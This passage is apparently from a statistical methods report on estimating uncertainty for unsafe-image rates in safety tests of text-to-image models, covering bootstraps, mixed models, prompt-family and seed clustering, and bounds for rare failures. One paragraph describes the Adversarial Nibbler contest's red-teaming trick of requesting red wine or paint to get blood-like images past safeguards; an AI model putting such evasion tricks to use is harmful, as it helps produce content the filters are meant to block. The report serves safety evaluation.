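The middle 95% of the resampled rates is called the percentile interval. It never extends below 0% or above 100%, but it can still be inaccurate in small tests. For the five prompts, 7.8% of resamples contain only the three clean prompts and so have an unsafe rate of zero, which puts the interval's lower limit at 0%. The true rate cannot be 0%, because the test produced unsafe images. The upper limit is 65%, well below the Wilson-type 77%. Anglin found the percentile bootstrap to be among the least accurate methods.

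The studentised bootstrap tries to correct this. In each resample, the tester also calculates a standard error $SE^*$ and records how many of these standard errors separate the resampled rate $\hat{p}^*$ from the original one:

$$t^* = \frac{\hat{p}^*-\hat{p}}{SE^*}$$

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $t^*$ then replace −1.96 and 1.96, and the interval is

$$\left[\hat{p}-t^*_{0.975}\,SE,\;\; \hat{p}-t^*_{0.025}\,SE\right]$$

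The upper percentile sets the lower limit, and the lower percentile sets the upper limit, because an estimate that tends to be too high needs a downward correction. This method allows for a skewed distribution and for uncertainty in the standard error. But it fails in any resample without an unsafe image, because $SE^*$ is then zero.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran both the percentile and the studentised bootstrap on a text test with 20 items and 84 outputs per item. For one effect on how often models refused, the percentile interval excluded zero, which would normally count as significant at the 5% level, but the studentised version gave a p-value of 0.062. With so few items, the choice of bootstrap can decide whether a borderline result counts as significant. For harmful answers, which were rarer, the statistical model could not be fitted in 26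 of 1,000 resamples. The paper dropped those resamples and relied on an ordinary formula for its main result.

Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. This holds for the unsafe rate when every prompt has the same number of seeds, because resampling prompts only approximates by simulation what the formula gives exactly. Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues show that the bootstrap does not compensate for a small number of prompts either. It is more useful for a median, a ranking or a ratio of two models' rates, where the formula is awkward or does not exist.

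The share of prompts with at least one unsafe image needs neither a bootstrap nor a clustering correction. Each prompt contributes a single zero or one, so the binomial formula applies with $N$ equal to the number of prompts. In the 256-prompt test, 109 prompts gave at least one unsafe image, which is 42.6% plus or minus 6.1 points.

### The maximum over 25 resampled prompts

In their evaluation of SafeDIG, Xue and colleagues use resampling for a different purpose, to estimate how badly a model can do on a random set of prompts. They calculate the percentage of unsafe images among each prompt's 10 images, draw 25 prompts with replacement and record the highest percentage. They repeat the draw 10,000 times and report the mean and standard deviation of the maxima.

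*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) used a similar statistic, the expected maximum over 25 prompts. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes a maximum, the highest score in batches of 25 images, and again reports a standard deviation after the plus-or-minus sign.

That standard deviation describes how much the worst prompt varies from one set of 25 prompts to another, not the uncertainty of the result. The procedure resamples whole prompts, as the correct bootstrap does, but each draw has only 25 prompts, while the test has 4,703. Testing twice as many prompts would make the unsafe rate more precise but leave this standard deviation about the same. Increasing the number of draws wouldn't shrink it either.

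The beta curves fitted to Xue and colleagues' published rates show how much the two quantities can differ. All figures in the table except the unsafe rates were calculated for this report.

| Model | Unsafe rate | 95% margin of the rate (points) | Maximum over 25 prompts, average ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 24.74% | 0.9 | 95% ± 8 |
| FLUX.1 Dev with SafeDIG | 11.51% | 0.6 | 71% ± 19 |

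The defended model has the more precise unsafe rate, but its maximum per-prompt rate has more than twice the spread. Without the defence, about 70% of the draws include a prompt whose 10 images were all unsafe, so the maximum is usually 100% and varies little. With the defence, the highest rate among the 25 prompts is very high in some draws and fairly low in others.

The average maximum estimates how bad the worst prompt is likely to be for someone who tries 25 of them. But it also depends on the number of seeds, because the maximum tends to pick out prompts that scored high by chance. With one image per prompt, each percentage is either 0 or 100, and FLUX.1 Dev would score 99.9% instead of 95%. Scores from tests with different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable.

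The 10,000 draws are also unnecessary. If $F(k)$ is the share of prompts with at most $k$ unsafe images out of 10, the average maximum, in percent, is exactly

$$100 - 10\sum_{k=0}^{9}F(k)^{25}$$

A bootstrap is worth the extra work here. To estimate the uncertainty of this formula's result, the tester would resample all 4,703 prompts, recalculate $F$ and the formula each time, and take the standard deviation of the results.

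## Models for prompt families, categories and shared seeds

Resampling whole prompts gives the right interval if the tester drew the prompts independently and started every image from its own noise. But several prompts may be rewordings of one idea or come from the same author, and many testers run the same short list of seeds on every prompt. Regression models can handle these overlaps because they can include several sources of variation at once. The simplest useful model includes only one source of variation, the prompt.

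### A random effect for each prompt

A logistic mixed model describes each prompt by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 0 for a rate of 50%, about −4 for a rate of 1.8%, and has no upper or lower limit. The model assumes that the log-odds of the prompts follow a bell curve:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

The term $u_i$ is the random effect of prompt $i$, its distance from the centre of the curve. Given $p_i$, the images from a prompt are independent trials, as in the beta-binomial model. The two models assume different shapes for the distribution of rates across prompts. The logistic model is also easier to extend, because it can include further terms for harm categories, prompt families and seeds.

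Fitting this model normally requires the full table of labels. But this version has only two parameters, so the unsafe rate and the share of clean prompts from the 256-prompt test determine it, as they did the beta curve. Numerical integration over the bell curve gives $\beta_0 \approx -4.0$ and $\tau \approx 3.5$. A prompt one standard deviation above the centre then fails 38% of the time, and one a standard deviation below fails 0.05% of the time.

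| Quantity for the 256-prompt test | Logistic mixed model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| Median per-prompt rate | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Average per-prompt rate | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| ICC of the zeros and ones | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| ICC of the hidden score | 0.79 | does not apply |
| Prompts expected to fail on all 16 seeds | 6.4 | about 4 |
| Margin for prompts like these (points) | 3.4 | 3.2 |

These figures are all calculated from the published shares. Friedrich and colleagues found six prompts that failed on every seed, which fits the logistic model slightly better, but six prompts are too few to choose between the curves. The choice hardly affects the interval because the two margins are close.

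### Two pairs of numbers that are easy to confuse

Regression software reports the intercept $\beta_0$, which converts to a rate of $1/(1+e^{4.0})$, or 1.8%. This is the rate of the median prompt by risk. The unsafe rate is the average over prompts, 15.6%, which is almost nine times as high because a minority of prompts fail most of the time.

Both numbers are correct, but only the average predicts how many unsafe images a test will produce. Converting the intercept to a rate and reporting it as the unsafe rate would make this model look far safer than it is. Converting the ends of a confidence interval for the intercept causes the same problem. The tester can estimate the average by drawing a hundred thousand values of $u_i$ from the fitted bell curve, converting each $\beta_0 + u_i$ to a rate, and taking the mean.

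The other pair of numbers is the two ICCs. Logistic software usually reports the one for the hidden score. The seed contributes a random part to that score, with a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, about 3.29, so this ICC is

$$\rho_{\text{score}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\pi^2/3} \approx \frac{12.4}{12.4+3.3} \approx 0.79$$

The ICC of the actual zeros and ones is 0.54. Cutting a score into two labels loses information, which weakens the correlation. Mistakenly using 0.79 in the design-effect formula would raise the margin from 3.4 points to 4.0.

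Fitting a linear mixed model directly to the zeros and ones avoids the conversion, because its ICC is already on the right scale. Rates near 0 or 1 break some of the model's assumptions, but this may matter little for splitting the variance. Messing fitted both linear and logistic models to results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Differences between questions made up 72.2% of the variance of the final score in the linear model and 71.4% in the logistic one.

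### Partial pooling of per-prompt rates

Suppose a tester generates only four images from a prompt and all four are unsafe. Those images alone give an estimated unsafe rate of 100% for the prompt. If the tester ignored differences between prompts, the estimate would be the overall rate, 15.6%. A mixed model gives an estimate between the two, and statisticians call this partial pooling.

For this prompt the calculation is short. Under the fitted logistic model, a randomly drawn prompt gives four unsafe images out of four with probability 6.08%, and five out of five with probability 5.28%. The chance that the fifth image is unsafe, given that the first four were, is therefore

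$$\frac{0.0528}{0.0608} \approx 0.87$$

The estimate is below 100% because quite a few prompts have rates of 80% or 90%, and these can also produce four unsafe images out of four. With 16 unsafe images out of 16, the estimate rises to 96%, because the prompt's own data count for more when there are more seeds. For a prompt with four safe images out of four, the model gives 3.1% instead of zero.

These estimates depend on the assumed curve. For the prompt with four unsafe images, the beta curve gives 83% rather than 87%. The estimates are still more sensible than the raw shares for listing the riskiest prompts, since raw shares from four seeds would leave a large tie at 100%. But they are unsuitable for measuring how much prompts differ, because partial pooling pulls them together and makes their variance smaller than the true between-prompt variance. The model's own $\tau$ does not have this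 problem.

Pooling can also understate the unsafe rate of a harm category if that rate is unusually high and the category has few prompts, because the model may pull the estimate towards the safer categories. This reduces the average error over all categories, but in a safety test the worst category may matter most. A table of pooled estimates should show the raw rates next to them.

### What a regression model gains over a formula

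On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found that a logistic-type mixed model narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy more than repeated runs did. The estimated accuracies stayed similar.

The models also estimated the difficulty of every question. Chemistry questions were unusually hard for the language models, while the question writers' own difficulty labels predicted little. In an image test, estimates like these could show that a category labelled "mild" contains many of the riskiest prompts.

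The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, and the gains Keller and colleagues report hold when the model is well specified. When one image model is tested with the same number of seeds on every prompt, the extra precision comes entirely from these assumptions, because the plain average already uses the data as well as any unbiased method can without assuming a shape for the spread of rates. If the log-odds do not follow a bell curve, as in a mixture of harmless and adversarial prompts, the narrower interval may be wrong.

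Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue for such models more broadly in *HiBayES*. Their framework, from the UK AI Security Institute, treats test results as nested, with repeated runs within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. Each level has its own random effects, and results in one subdomain help to estimate the others. The main benefit they claim is stable estimates from small tests, including those with fewer than 20 data points.

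The framework is Bayesian. The tester starts with a prior distribution for every parameter, and the software combines it with the data to produce a range of plausible values. This suits decisions about thresholds. If a policy forbids release above an unsafe rate of 25%, the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is more useful than a single estimate of the rate, because estimates of 24.9% and 25.1% are not meaningfully different.

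In exchange, the tester has to choose priors, specify how the levels are related, and check that the simulation behind the estimates has converged. With fewer than 20 data points, the priors can strongly influence the estimates, so any stability is partly a result of the tester's prior assumptions.

Luettgau and colleagues also object to averaging the repeated runs of each question before the analysis, because this removes the variation between runs and can make results overconfident. Averaging does not cause this problem for the unsafe rate with equal numbers of seeds, because the spread of the row averages already includes the seed noise. The objection is stronger when the numbers of seeds differ, or when the tester wants to know how much of the variation comes from seeds.

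Kuhn and Couch (2025) criticise standard-error formulas in their conference talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, calling Miller's paper on error bars "not wrong statistically" but "very myopic". They argue that regression models have handled this kind of data for half a century and adapt to almost any design. Their example has 25 programming questions, three language models and three runs per question, with answers graded incorrect, partly correct or correct. A formula for proportions cannot use the middle grade without assigning it an arbitrary score, but a regression for ordered grades can. An image judge that distinguished mild from severe violations would raise the same difficulty.

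Their results also show that a Bayesian probability can sound much stronger than a p-value that reflects nearly the same evidence. The ordinary analysis found no clear difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1 (p = 0.156), while the Bayesian analysis gave a 92.3% probability that Claude was better. Halving the p-value and subtracting the result from one gives 92.2%, almost the same figure.

The formula based on row averages is enough for a single unsafe rate from a balanced test, and it can fail in fewer ways than a regression model. The regression model becomes worthwhile when the test groups prompts into families or categories, or reuses the same seeds across prompts.

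### Clusters above the prompt

Prompts may resemble one another because a tester filled one template with different nouns, asked a language model for ten paraphrases of each request, or collected prompts from a few forum users. If such prompts tend to fail together, the individual prompt is no longer the right unit to resample.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that make image models produce unsafe pictures. The 88 people who submitted results contributed unevenly, from 1 to 583 prompt-image pairs each, with a median of 3. One person supplied about 37% of the total. Many people used the same kind of trick, such as asking for red wine, tomato juice, fruit punch, red paint or jam to get pictures that look like blood.

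If a later test reused this collection, how many independent authors would it have? The answer depends on the average size of the group that a randomly chosen pair belongs to:

$$\nu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_g n_g^2$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of pairs from author $g$ and $N$ is the total, 1,518. The published average and standard deviation of pairs per author imply that $\nu$ is roughly 260, although the average is only 17. The design effect is $1+(\nu-1)\rho_{\text{author}}$, where $\rho_{\text{author}}$ is the correlation between two pairs from one author. Even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 14, which reduces 1,518 pairs to an effective sample of about 108. If each author's pairs always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be about six, despite there being 88 authors.

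Quaye and colleagues handled the imbalance by randomly sampling 147 pairs from the most active contributor and repeating their analysis ten times. By the same calculation, this cap raises the minimum effective number of authors from about six to about 15. It also changes what the average describes, because that person's style has less weight.

For equal-sized families the variance formula simply gains a term. With $F$ families, $r$ prompts per family and $m$ seeds per prompt,

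$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{family}}}{F} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{Fr} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{Frm}$$

Adding paraphrases to each template shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. If the 256 prompts had been 64 templates with four paraphrases each, and half of the between-prompt variance lay between templates, the margin at an ICC of 0.49 would be 5.0 points instead of 3.2.

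Whether to cluster at the higher level depends first on how the tester chose the groups. If the templates or authors are a sample and the claim extends to others, they should be the clusters, and the bootstrap should draw whole families with all their prompts. If the test contains every group the claim is about, as with Friedrich and colleagues' nine harm categories, the groups should be fixed terms in the model. In the R package lme4, a test with both kinds of group could use the formula `unsafe ~ category + (1 | template/prompt)`.

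### Testing whether families matter

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, describe the risks of clustering at too low or too high a level. They cite simulations in which tests that ignored clustering gave false alarms more than 50% of the time instead of 5%, and confidence intervals that were too narrow by a factor of five or more. Clustering at too high a level is safer in principle, but it leaves fewer clusters, which makes the standard error unreliable and real effects harder to detect.

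Their test compares the two variance estimates. For the unsafe rate, take each prompt's number of unsafe images and subtract the number expected at the overall rate. Call the result $s_{gh}$ for prompt $h$ in family $g$. Apart from small-sample corrections, the test statistic is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_g\Bigl(\sum_h s_{gh}\Bigr)^2 - \sum_g\sum_h s_{gh}^2 = \sum_g\sum_{h\neq h'} s_{gh}\,s_{gh'}$$

The right-hand side is a sum of products over every pair of different prompts within a family. If families do not matter, positive and negative products roughly cancel. If the prompts in a family tend to be risky or safe together, the sum is positive. MacKinnon and colleagues divide the sum by its standard error or use a bootstrap to judge whether it is larger than expected by chance.

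The five prompts worked by hand earlier had 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 unsafe images, against an expected count of 1 each, so their differences are −1, −1, −1, 0 and 3. Suppose the first three prompts came from one template and the last two from another. The family totals are then −3 and 3, and their squares add up to 18. The squares of the individual differences add up to 12, so $\hat\theta$ is 18 − 12 = 6.

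A simple check for a family effect is to shuffle the family labels. There are ten ways to split five prompts into groups of three and two, and the actual split gives the largest $\hat\theta$ of the ten. The p-value is therefore 1 in 10, the lowest possible with so few prompts. Small tests often miss a family effect large enough to make the interval unreliable, so a non-significant result does not prove that the families can be ignored.

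Researchers also disagree about what the test can determine. MacKinnon and colleagues acknowledge the design-based view of Abadie and colleagues but take the traditional one, in which every dataset is a random outcome of a repeatable process. For prompt families, the two views usually lead to the same practice. If the templates are a small sample from many possible ones, clustering by template is best regardless of the test result, provided there are enough templates. The test is most useful when the tester does not know whether a grouping, such as the website a prompt came from, matters.

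### When every prompt uses the same seeds

In a table with one row per prompt and one column per seed, prompt families group the rows, and sharing seeds across prompts links the results within each column. If every prompt has one image generated from seed 7, and that seed's starting noise makes unsafe images slightly more likely whatever the prompt, the results in that column are correlated.

Seeds have recognisable effects on images. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, a classifier learned to identify an image's seed with more than 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale images, large areas of sky or visible borders, and seeds also influenced the position and size of objects. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that certain seeds were much better at producing the requested number and arrangement of objects. Neither result is about safety, but a seed that favours large, central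 figures could plausibly also affect how often images show nudity.

*VisualPrompter* (2025), which measured how well images match their prompts, is a counterexample. Its results on more than a thousand prompts hardly changed across five seeds. The paper attributes this partly to the large number of prompts, which averages out the randomness. Averaging reduces noise that differs from prompt to prompt, but it would not reduce an effect common to all prompts, so the stable results suggest that any common effect on matching was small.

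To include seed effects, write each label as an overall rate plus a prompt effect, a seed effect and a remainder, with variances $\sigma_A^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. For $n$ prompts that all use the same $m$ seeds,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nm}$$

The middle term does not contain $n$, so adding prompts cannot reduce it, and only more seeds can. Messing describes the same problem for tests in which all items share one judge and one wording of the instructions. In simulations, the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals got worse as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the shared choices stayed the same.

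The formula also shows that the seed term matters most in tests with many prompts and few shared seeds. Suppose unsafe rates differ between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With 16 shared seeds, the seed term adds a standard error of only 0.15 points, which is negligible next to the 1.6 points from the choice of 256 prompts. With 10,000 prompts and one shared seed, it adds the full 0.6 points. For a model with an unsafe rate of 16.6%, including the seed term would then raise the margin of error from 0.7 to 1.4 points. Variation between seeds can't be estimated from a single seed, so the data would not reveal the problem.

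### The seed matrix in *No Safe Dose*

Friedrich and colleagues published data on how unsafe rates vary with the seed. For the model with 1.21% unsafe training data, they report 25 rates in a five-by-five matrix, with one row for each training seed and one column for each generation seed. The training and generation seeds are the same: 42, 137, 314, 789 and 1331. A second matrix covers five copies trained on data with no flagged images.

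In both of these matrices, the first row is identical to the first column, which looks wrong. The model trained with seed 42 has rates of 20.6, 21.8, 22.0, 22.4 and 22.3% for the five generation seeds, and the five models have the same rates, in the same order, for generation seed 42. There is no reason for this to happen in one matrix, let alone both, so it is probably a copying error. It is safer to leave out seed 42 as both a training seed and a generation seed, which leaves four of each.

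One more row is suspicious in the matrix for 0% unsafe data. The model trained with seed 137 has rates of 13.6, 13.5 and 14.0% for three generation seeds and 19.9% for the fourth. A six-point difference is far too large for chance variation over 10,000 images, so the table below leaves that model out as well.

| Generation seed | Average unsafe rate, 1.21% unsafe data (4 models) | Average unsafe rate, 0% unsafe data (3 models) |
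|---|---|---|
| 137 | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| 314 | 22.6% | 19.7% |
| 789 | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| 1331 | 21.0% | 18.0% |

These averages are calculated from the published matrix. For the models trained on 1.21% unsafe data, they have a standard deviation of 0.67 points. If each image had its own independent noise, a single run of 10,000 images at this unsafe rate would have a standard error of at most 0.41 points. Averaging four models would normally reduce that, but the models may respond alike to the same prompt and noise, which would make the reduction small. Independent noise would therefore produce a spread of at most 0.41 points, well below the observed 0.67.

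With only four seeds, this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If the noise were at its upper limit, a spread this wide would occur about one time in twenty. A more realistic limit is 0.3 points, because every run uses the same prompts, so only the within-prompt variance counts. At that limit, the spread would occur roughly one time in a thousand. But four values give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 2.5 points.

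The seeds also have the same order in both columns of the table, from 314 as the least safe to 1331 as the safest. Including the suspicious model doesn't change the order. Two random rankings of four seeds would agree one time in 24. However, both groups of models used the same prompts and generation seeds, so some of the agreement could come from models responding similarly to particular combinations of prompt and noise.

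Friedrich and colleagues do not state whether every prompt in a run started from the same noise. If every prompt did, a common seed effect is the natural explanation for the large spread. If the random number generator instead continued from one prompt to the next, the images in a run started from different noise, and the spread must have another cause, such as a difference between the runs. The released images might settle the question, since images that start from the same noise often share layout features.

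In either case, the published interval for these models, 21.5% to 22.1%, is too narrow to support claims about other generation seeds. It is calculated as if the 25 rates were independent, although each seed supplies five of them and some appear to be duplicates. An interval based on the averages of the four remaining generation seeds has a margin of about 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.3. The wider margin does not undermine the paper's main finding, which rests on much larger differences between training datasets.

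### Resampling prompts and seeds separately

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, offers a way to include both kinds of variation without fitting a model. For the 256-prompt test, assuming a shared list of 16 seeds, each resample has three steps:

1. Draw 256 prompts at random with replacement.
2. Draw 16 seeds at random with replacement, once for the whole table.
3. Keep the labels where the drawn prompts and drawn seeds meet, and calculate the unsafe rate.

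If a bootstrap resample draws a prompt twice and a seed three times, it includes their shared image six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates this rule with people responding to words. All prompts must use the same draw of seeds, because drawing new seeds within each prompt, as in the two-stage bootstrap, would split up each seed's column of images and lose the common seed effect.

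*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) traces the idea to a 1987 method for educational tests that resampled both people and questions. The paper replaces resampling with random weights. Each prompt and each seed gets a weight, and each image is weighted by the product of the two. If the weights are always positive, no image drops out completely, which is useful when a test has only a few unsafe images.

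Owen developed the method for data such as film ratings, where viewers and films both matter. The Netflix dataset had more than 100 million ratings, and Sunday ratings were 0.02 points higher than Tuesday ratings on average. Treating the ratings as independent would have been badly misleading, because the ordinary bootstrap understates the contribution of films to the variance by a factor of roughly $\nu$, the average group size, which was about 56,200 for films. Under the stricter method, the difference between the days was still about eight standard deviations.

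No bootstrap is exactly right for such tables. Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that this is true even for the average of a complete table. The pigeonhole bootstrap gives intervals that are too wide because it overestimates the variance by about twice the naive variance, but this excess is small in a large table. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes accurate for averages and many other statistics as the numbers of rows and columns both grow. For the 256 prompts with an ICC of 0.49 and no seed effect, the margin would be 3.4 points instead of 3.2.

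The bootstrap has little data to resample when there are few seeds. If there are only two, half of all resamples contain the same seed twice. Two seeds are too few to describe a population of seeds, and the same is true of prompts.

For the unsafe rate alone, a formula avoids the excess. Calculate the variance $s^2_{\text{rows}}$ of the prompt averages and the variance $s^2_{\text{cols}}$ of the seed averages. Then subtract both averages from each label, add back the overall rate, and divide the sum of the squared results by $(n-1)(m-1)$ to get $s^2_{\text{rest}}$. The standard error follows from

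$$SE^2 = \frac{s^2_{\text{rows}}}{n} + \frac{s^2_{\text{cols}}}{m} - \frac{s^2_{\text{rest}}}{nm}$$

The subtraction prevents double-counting the leftover noise, which is in both the row and the column averages. If there is no common seed effect, the last two terms roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary prompt-based standard error.

A mixed model can do the same with an extra term for the seed, `(1 | seed)`. A tester with shared seeds should at least report the unsafe rate for each seed. In the 256-prompt test, chance alone would make those 16 rates vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A seed effect of 0.6 points would be impossible to see in those rates, but also too small to matter.

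### Seeds that overlap between neighbouring prompts

Some tests fall between a shared list and independent seeds. In their evaluation of SafeDIG, Xue and colleagues calculated the ten seeds for each of their 4,703 prompts from

$$\text{seed} = 42 + i + k$$

where $i$ is the position of the prompt in the list and $k$ is the number of the image within the prompt. If both counts start at 0, the first prompt uses seeds 42 to 51, the second 43 to 52, and so on. Neighbouring prompts share nine of their ten seeds, and prompts ten or more places apart share none. Nearly every seed serves ten prompts.

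The overlap in seeds adds almost no uncertainty to the overall unsafe rate. The test uses 4,712 different seeds, so the effects of shared seeds average out nearly as well as the prompt effects do. With a seed standard deviation of 0.6 points, the overlap would contribute a standard error of about 0.01 points. If all prompts had shared the same ten seeds, the contribution would have been 0.19 points.

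The overlap could matter more if similar prompts are next to each other in the list. Two nearly identical prompts with the same starting noise may give almost the same picture, and nine such pairs of pictures would then look like independent evidence. Resampling whole families of similar prompts would capture this correlation, which resampling single prompts would miss.

The pigeonhole bootstrap is a poor choice for this design. Each prompt is run with only ten of the 4,712 seeds, so the prompt-by-seed table is almost entirely empty and the excess variance is no longer small. For FLUX.1 Dev without a defence, where the between-prompt and within-prompt variances are about equal, Owen's formula implies a margin about 17% too wide. The ordinary prompt bootstrap is more accurate. Changing the seed rule slightly, to $42 + 10i + k$, would also have removed the overlap by giving every image its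 own seed.

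## Bounds when unsafe images are rare or absent

All the intervals so far use the unsafe images to estimate how much prompts differ. An unsafe rate of 15% provides plenty of these images, but a well-defended model may produce none in thousands of images, or only a few, all from one or two prompts.

### Where the usual corrections break down

Suppose one prompt in a hundred always gives an unsafe image and the others never do, so the true unsafe rate is 1%. A tester draws 100 prompts and runs 50 seeds on each. The test has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of containing no risky prompts. All 5,000 images are then safe, the estimated standard error is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. If the test contains one risky prompt, the estimate is 1% and the standard error is also 1 point. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 63% of tests, because the standard error is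 smallest when the estimated rate is too low.

The small-sample corrections are not enough when unsafe images are rare or absent, because they all start from the estimated standard error. The bootstrap can only resample prompts that are already in the test. If the worst prompt produced 3 unsafe images out of 50, no resample will contain a worse prompt. If no prompt produced an unsafe image, every resample will have an unsafe rate of 0%.

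Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width confidence intervals on a 20-question test of language models. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a study has a serious adverse effect. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* notes that such studies often report no interval, and recommends calculating one from the exact binomial distribution.

### No unsafe image in 5,000

The exact calculation asks how high the unsafe rate could be before a clean result became implausible. For a 95% upper bound, "implausible" means a probability below 5%. If $N$ images are independent, they are all safe with probability $(1-\mu)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

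$$N\log(1-\mu) = \log 0.05 \approx -3.0, \qquad \mu \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

When none of $N$ images is unsafe, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about $3/N$ on the unsafe rate. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit, so the 3 becomes 3.7. For 100 prompts with 50 seeds each, $N = 5{,}000$ and the one-sided bound is 0.06%.

If the seed makes no difference, the 50 images from a prompt count as one observation, so $N = 100$ and the bound is 3%. This bound is valid however strong the clustering is, because a prompt with per-prompt rate $p$ produces no unsafe images over 50 seeds with probability at most $1-p$. The true bound is therefore between 0.06% and 3%.

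The beta-binomial model gives a value in between. After $r$ safe images from a prompt, the next one is unsafe with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+r)$, which in terms of the unsafe rate and the ICC is

$$\mu \times \frac{1-\rho}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

The fraction is the value of one more seed, compared with an image from a new prompt. With $\rho = 0.5$ it equals $1/(r+1)$, so the first seed counts fully, the second counts as half an image, the third as a third, and so on. Fifty seeds add up to

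$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{50} \approx 4.5$$

When $\mu$ is small, a hundred prompts with no unsafe images provide about as much information as 450 independent images, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of $3/450$, or about 0.7%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $\rho$. The last column uses the ordinary effective sample size, $5{,}000/(1+49\rho)$, in place of the beta curve.

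| ICC | Upper bound, beta-binomial | Upper bound, effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.27% | 0.64% |
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The columns differ by a factor of two in the middle because populations with the same ICC can distribute risk differently across prompts. With an ICC of 0.5 and a very low unsafe rate, the beta curve spreads the risk over prompts with many different rates. Some of those rates are low, and 50 seeds are good at finding prompts that fail 5% of the time. In another population with the same ICC, a few prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. A handful of seeds is enough to expose any risky prompt there, so extra seeds add almost nothing. The bound for that population is 1.5%.

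The last column is in fact close to the worst case for any shape. If $k$ is the number of unsafe images from a prompt, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$P(k \ge 1) \;\ge\; \frac{E[k]^2}{E[k^2]} \;\approx\; \frac{m\mu}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

for small $\mu$. So each prompt is worth at least as many independent images as the design effect implies. A tester who trusts the borrowed ICC but not the beta curve should report 1.5% instead of 0.7%.

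### Where the ICC can come from

A table of zeros contains no information about clustering. If the unsafe rate is zero, the table will be all zeros whatever the ICC $\rho$ is, so every value of $\rho$ fits the data perfectly. The ICC has to come from an earlier test or a prior assumption.

Friedrich and colleagues' 256 prompts gave an ICC of 0.49, but their model had an unsafe rate of 15.58%, and the ICC at a much lower rate depends on how the model became safer. If a defence cuts every per-prompt rate to a tenth, the unsafe rate falls to about 1.6% and the ICC falls to 0.04. If the defence instead eliminates unsafe images for nine prompts out of ten and leaves the tenth unchanged, the unsafe rate is the same but the ICC rises to 0.56. For the 100-by-50 test, the beta-binomial bounds with these two ICCs are 0.11% and 0.78%, respectively.

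Real defences do not follow a single pattern. In the figures calculated earlier, SafeDIG left the ICC near 0.5 on one image model and lowered it to 0.34 on another. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply only to the set of prompts and test procedure that produced them.

The best source for an estimate of $\rho$ is probably an earlier version of the same model, tested on similar prompts with the same judge. Even then, the tester should report the bound for several values of $\rho$, including a high one, because reporting it only for a convenient value would hide the most important assumption.

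### Exact intervals on an effective sample size

When a test produces a few unsafe images, the Clopper–Pearson interval replaces the rule of three. Its 95% upper bound is the unsafe-image rate at which the test would have a 5% chance of producing no more unsafe images than it did. When there are no unsafe images, this bound is approximately the one the rule of three gives.

Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, adapted this interval to clustered surveys, with applications to HIV and cocaine use. In an image test, the tester estimates the design effect from the data and puts the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, together with the matching number of unsafe images, $\hat{p}\,n_{\text{eff}}$, which need not be whole. The effective sample size also shrinks by the factor

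$$\left(\frac{t_{N-1}}{t_{d}}\right)^2$$

where $t_{N-1}$ and $t_d$ are critical values of the t distribution and $d$ is the number of prompts minus the number of strata (groups, such as harm categories, from which the tester drew prompts separately). For 100 prompts from one list, this small-sample correction lowers the effective sample size by only about 2%.

The method gives no interval when there are no unsafe images. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which uses these intervals to decide which percentages to publish, had to add a rule for zero counts. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, tell analysts to use the raw sample size and flag the estimate for review by a statistician. For the 100-by-50 test, using the raw sample size would mean treating all 5,000 images as independent. That is the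 most optimistic choice available, so the review is essential.

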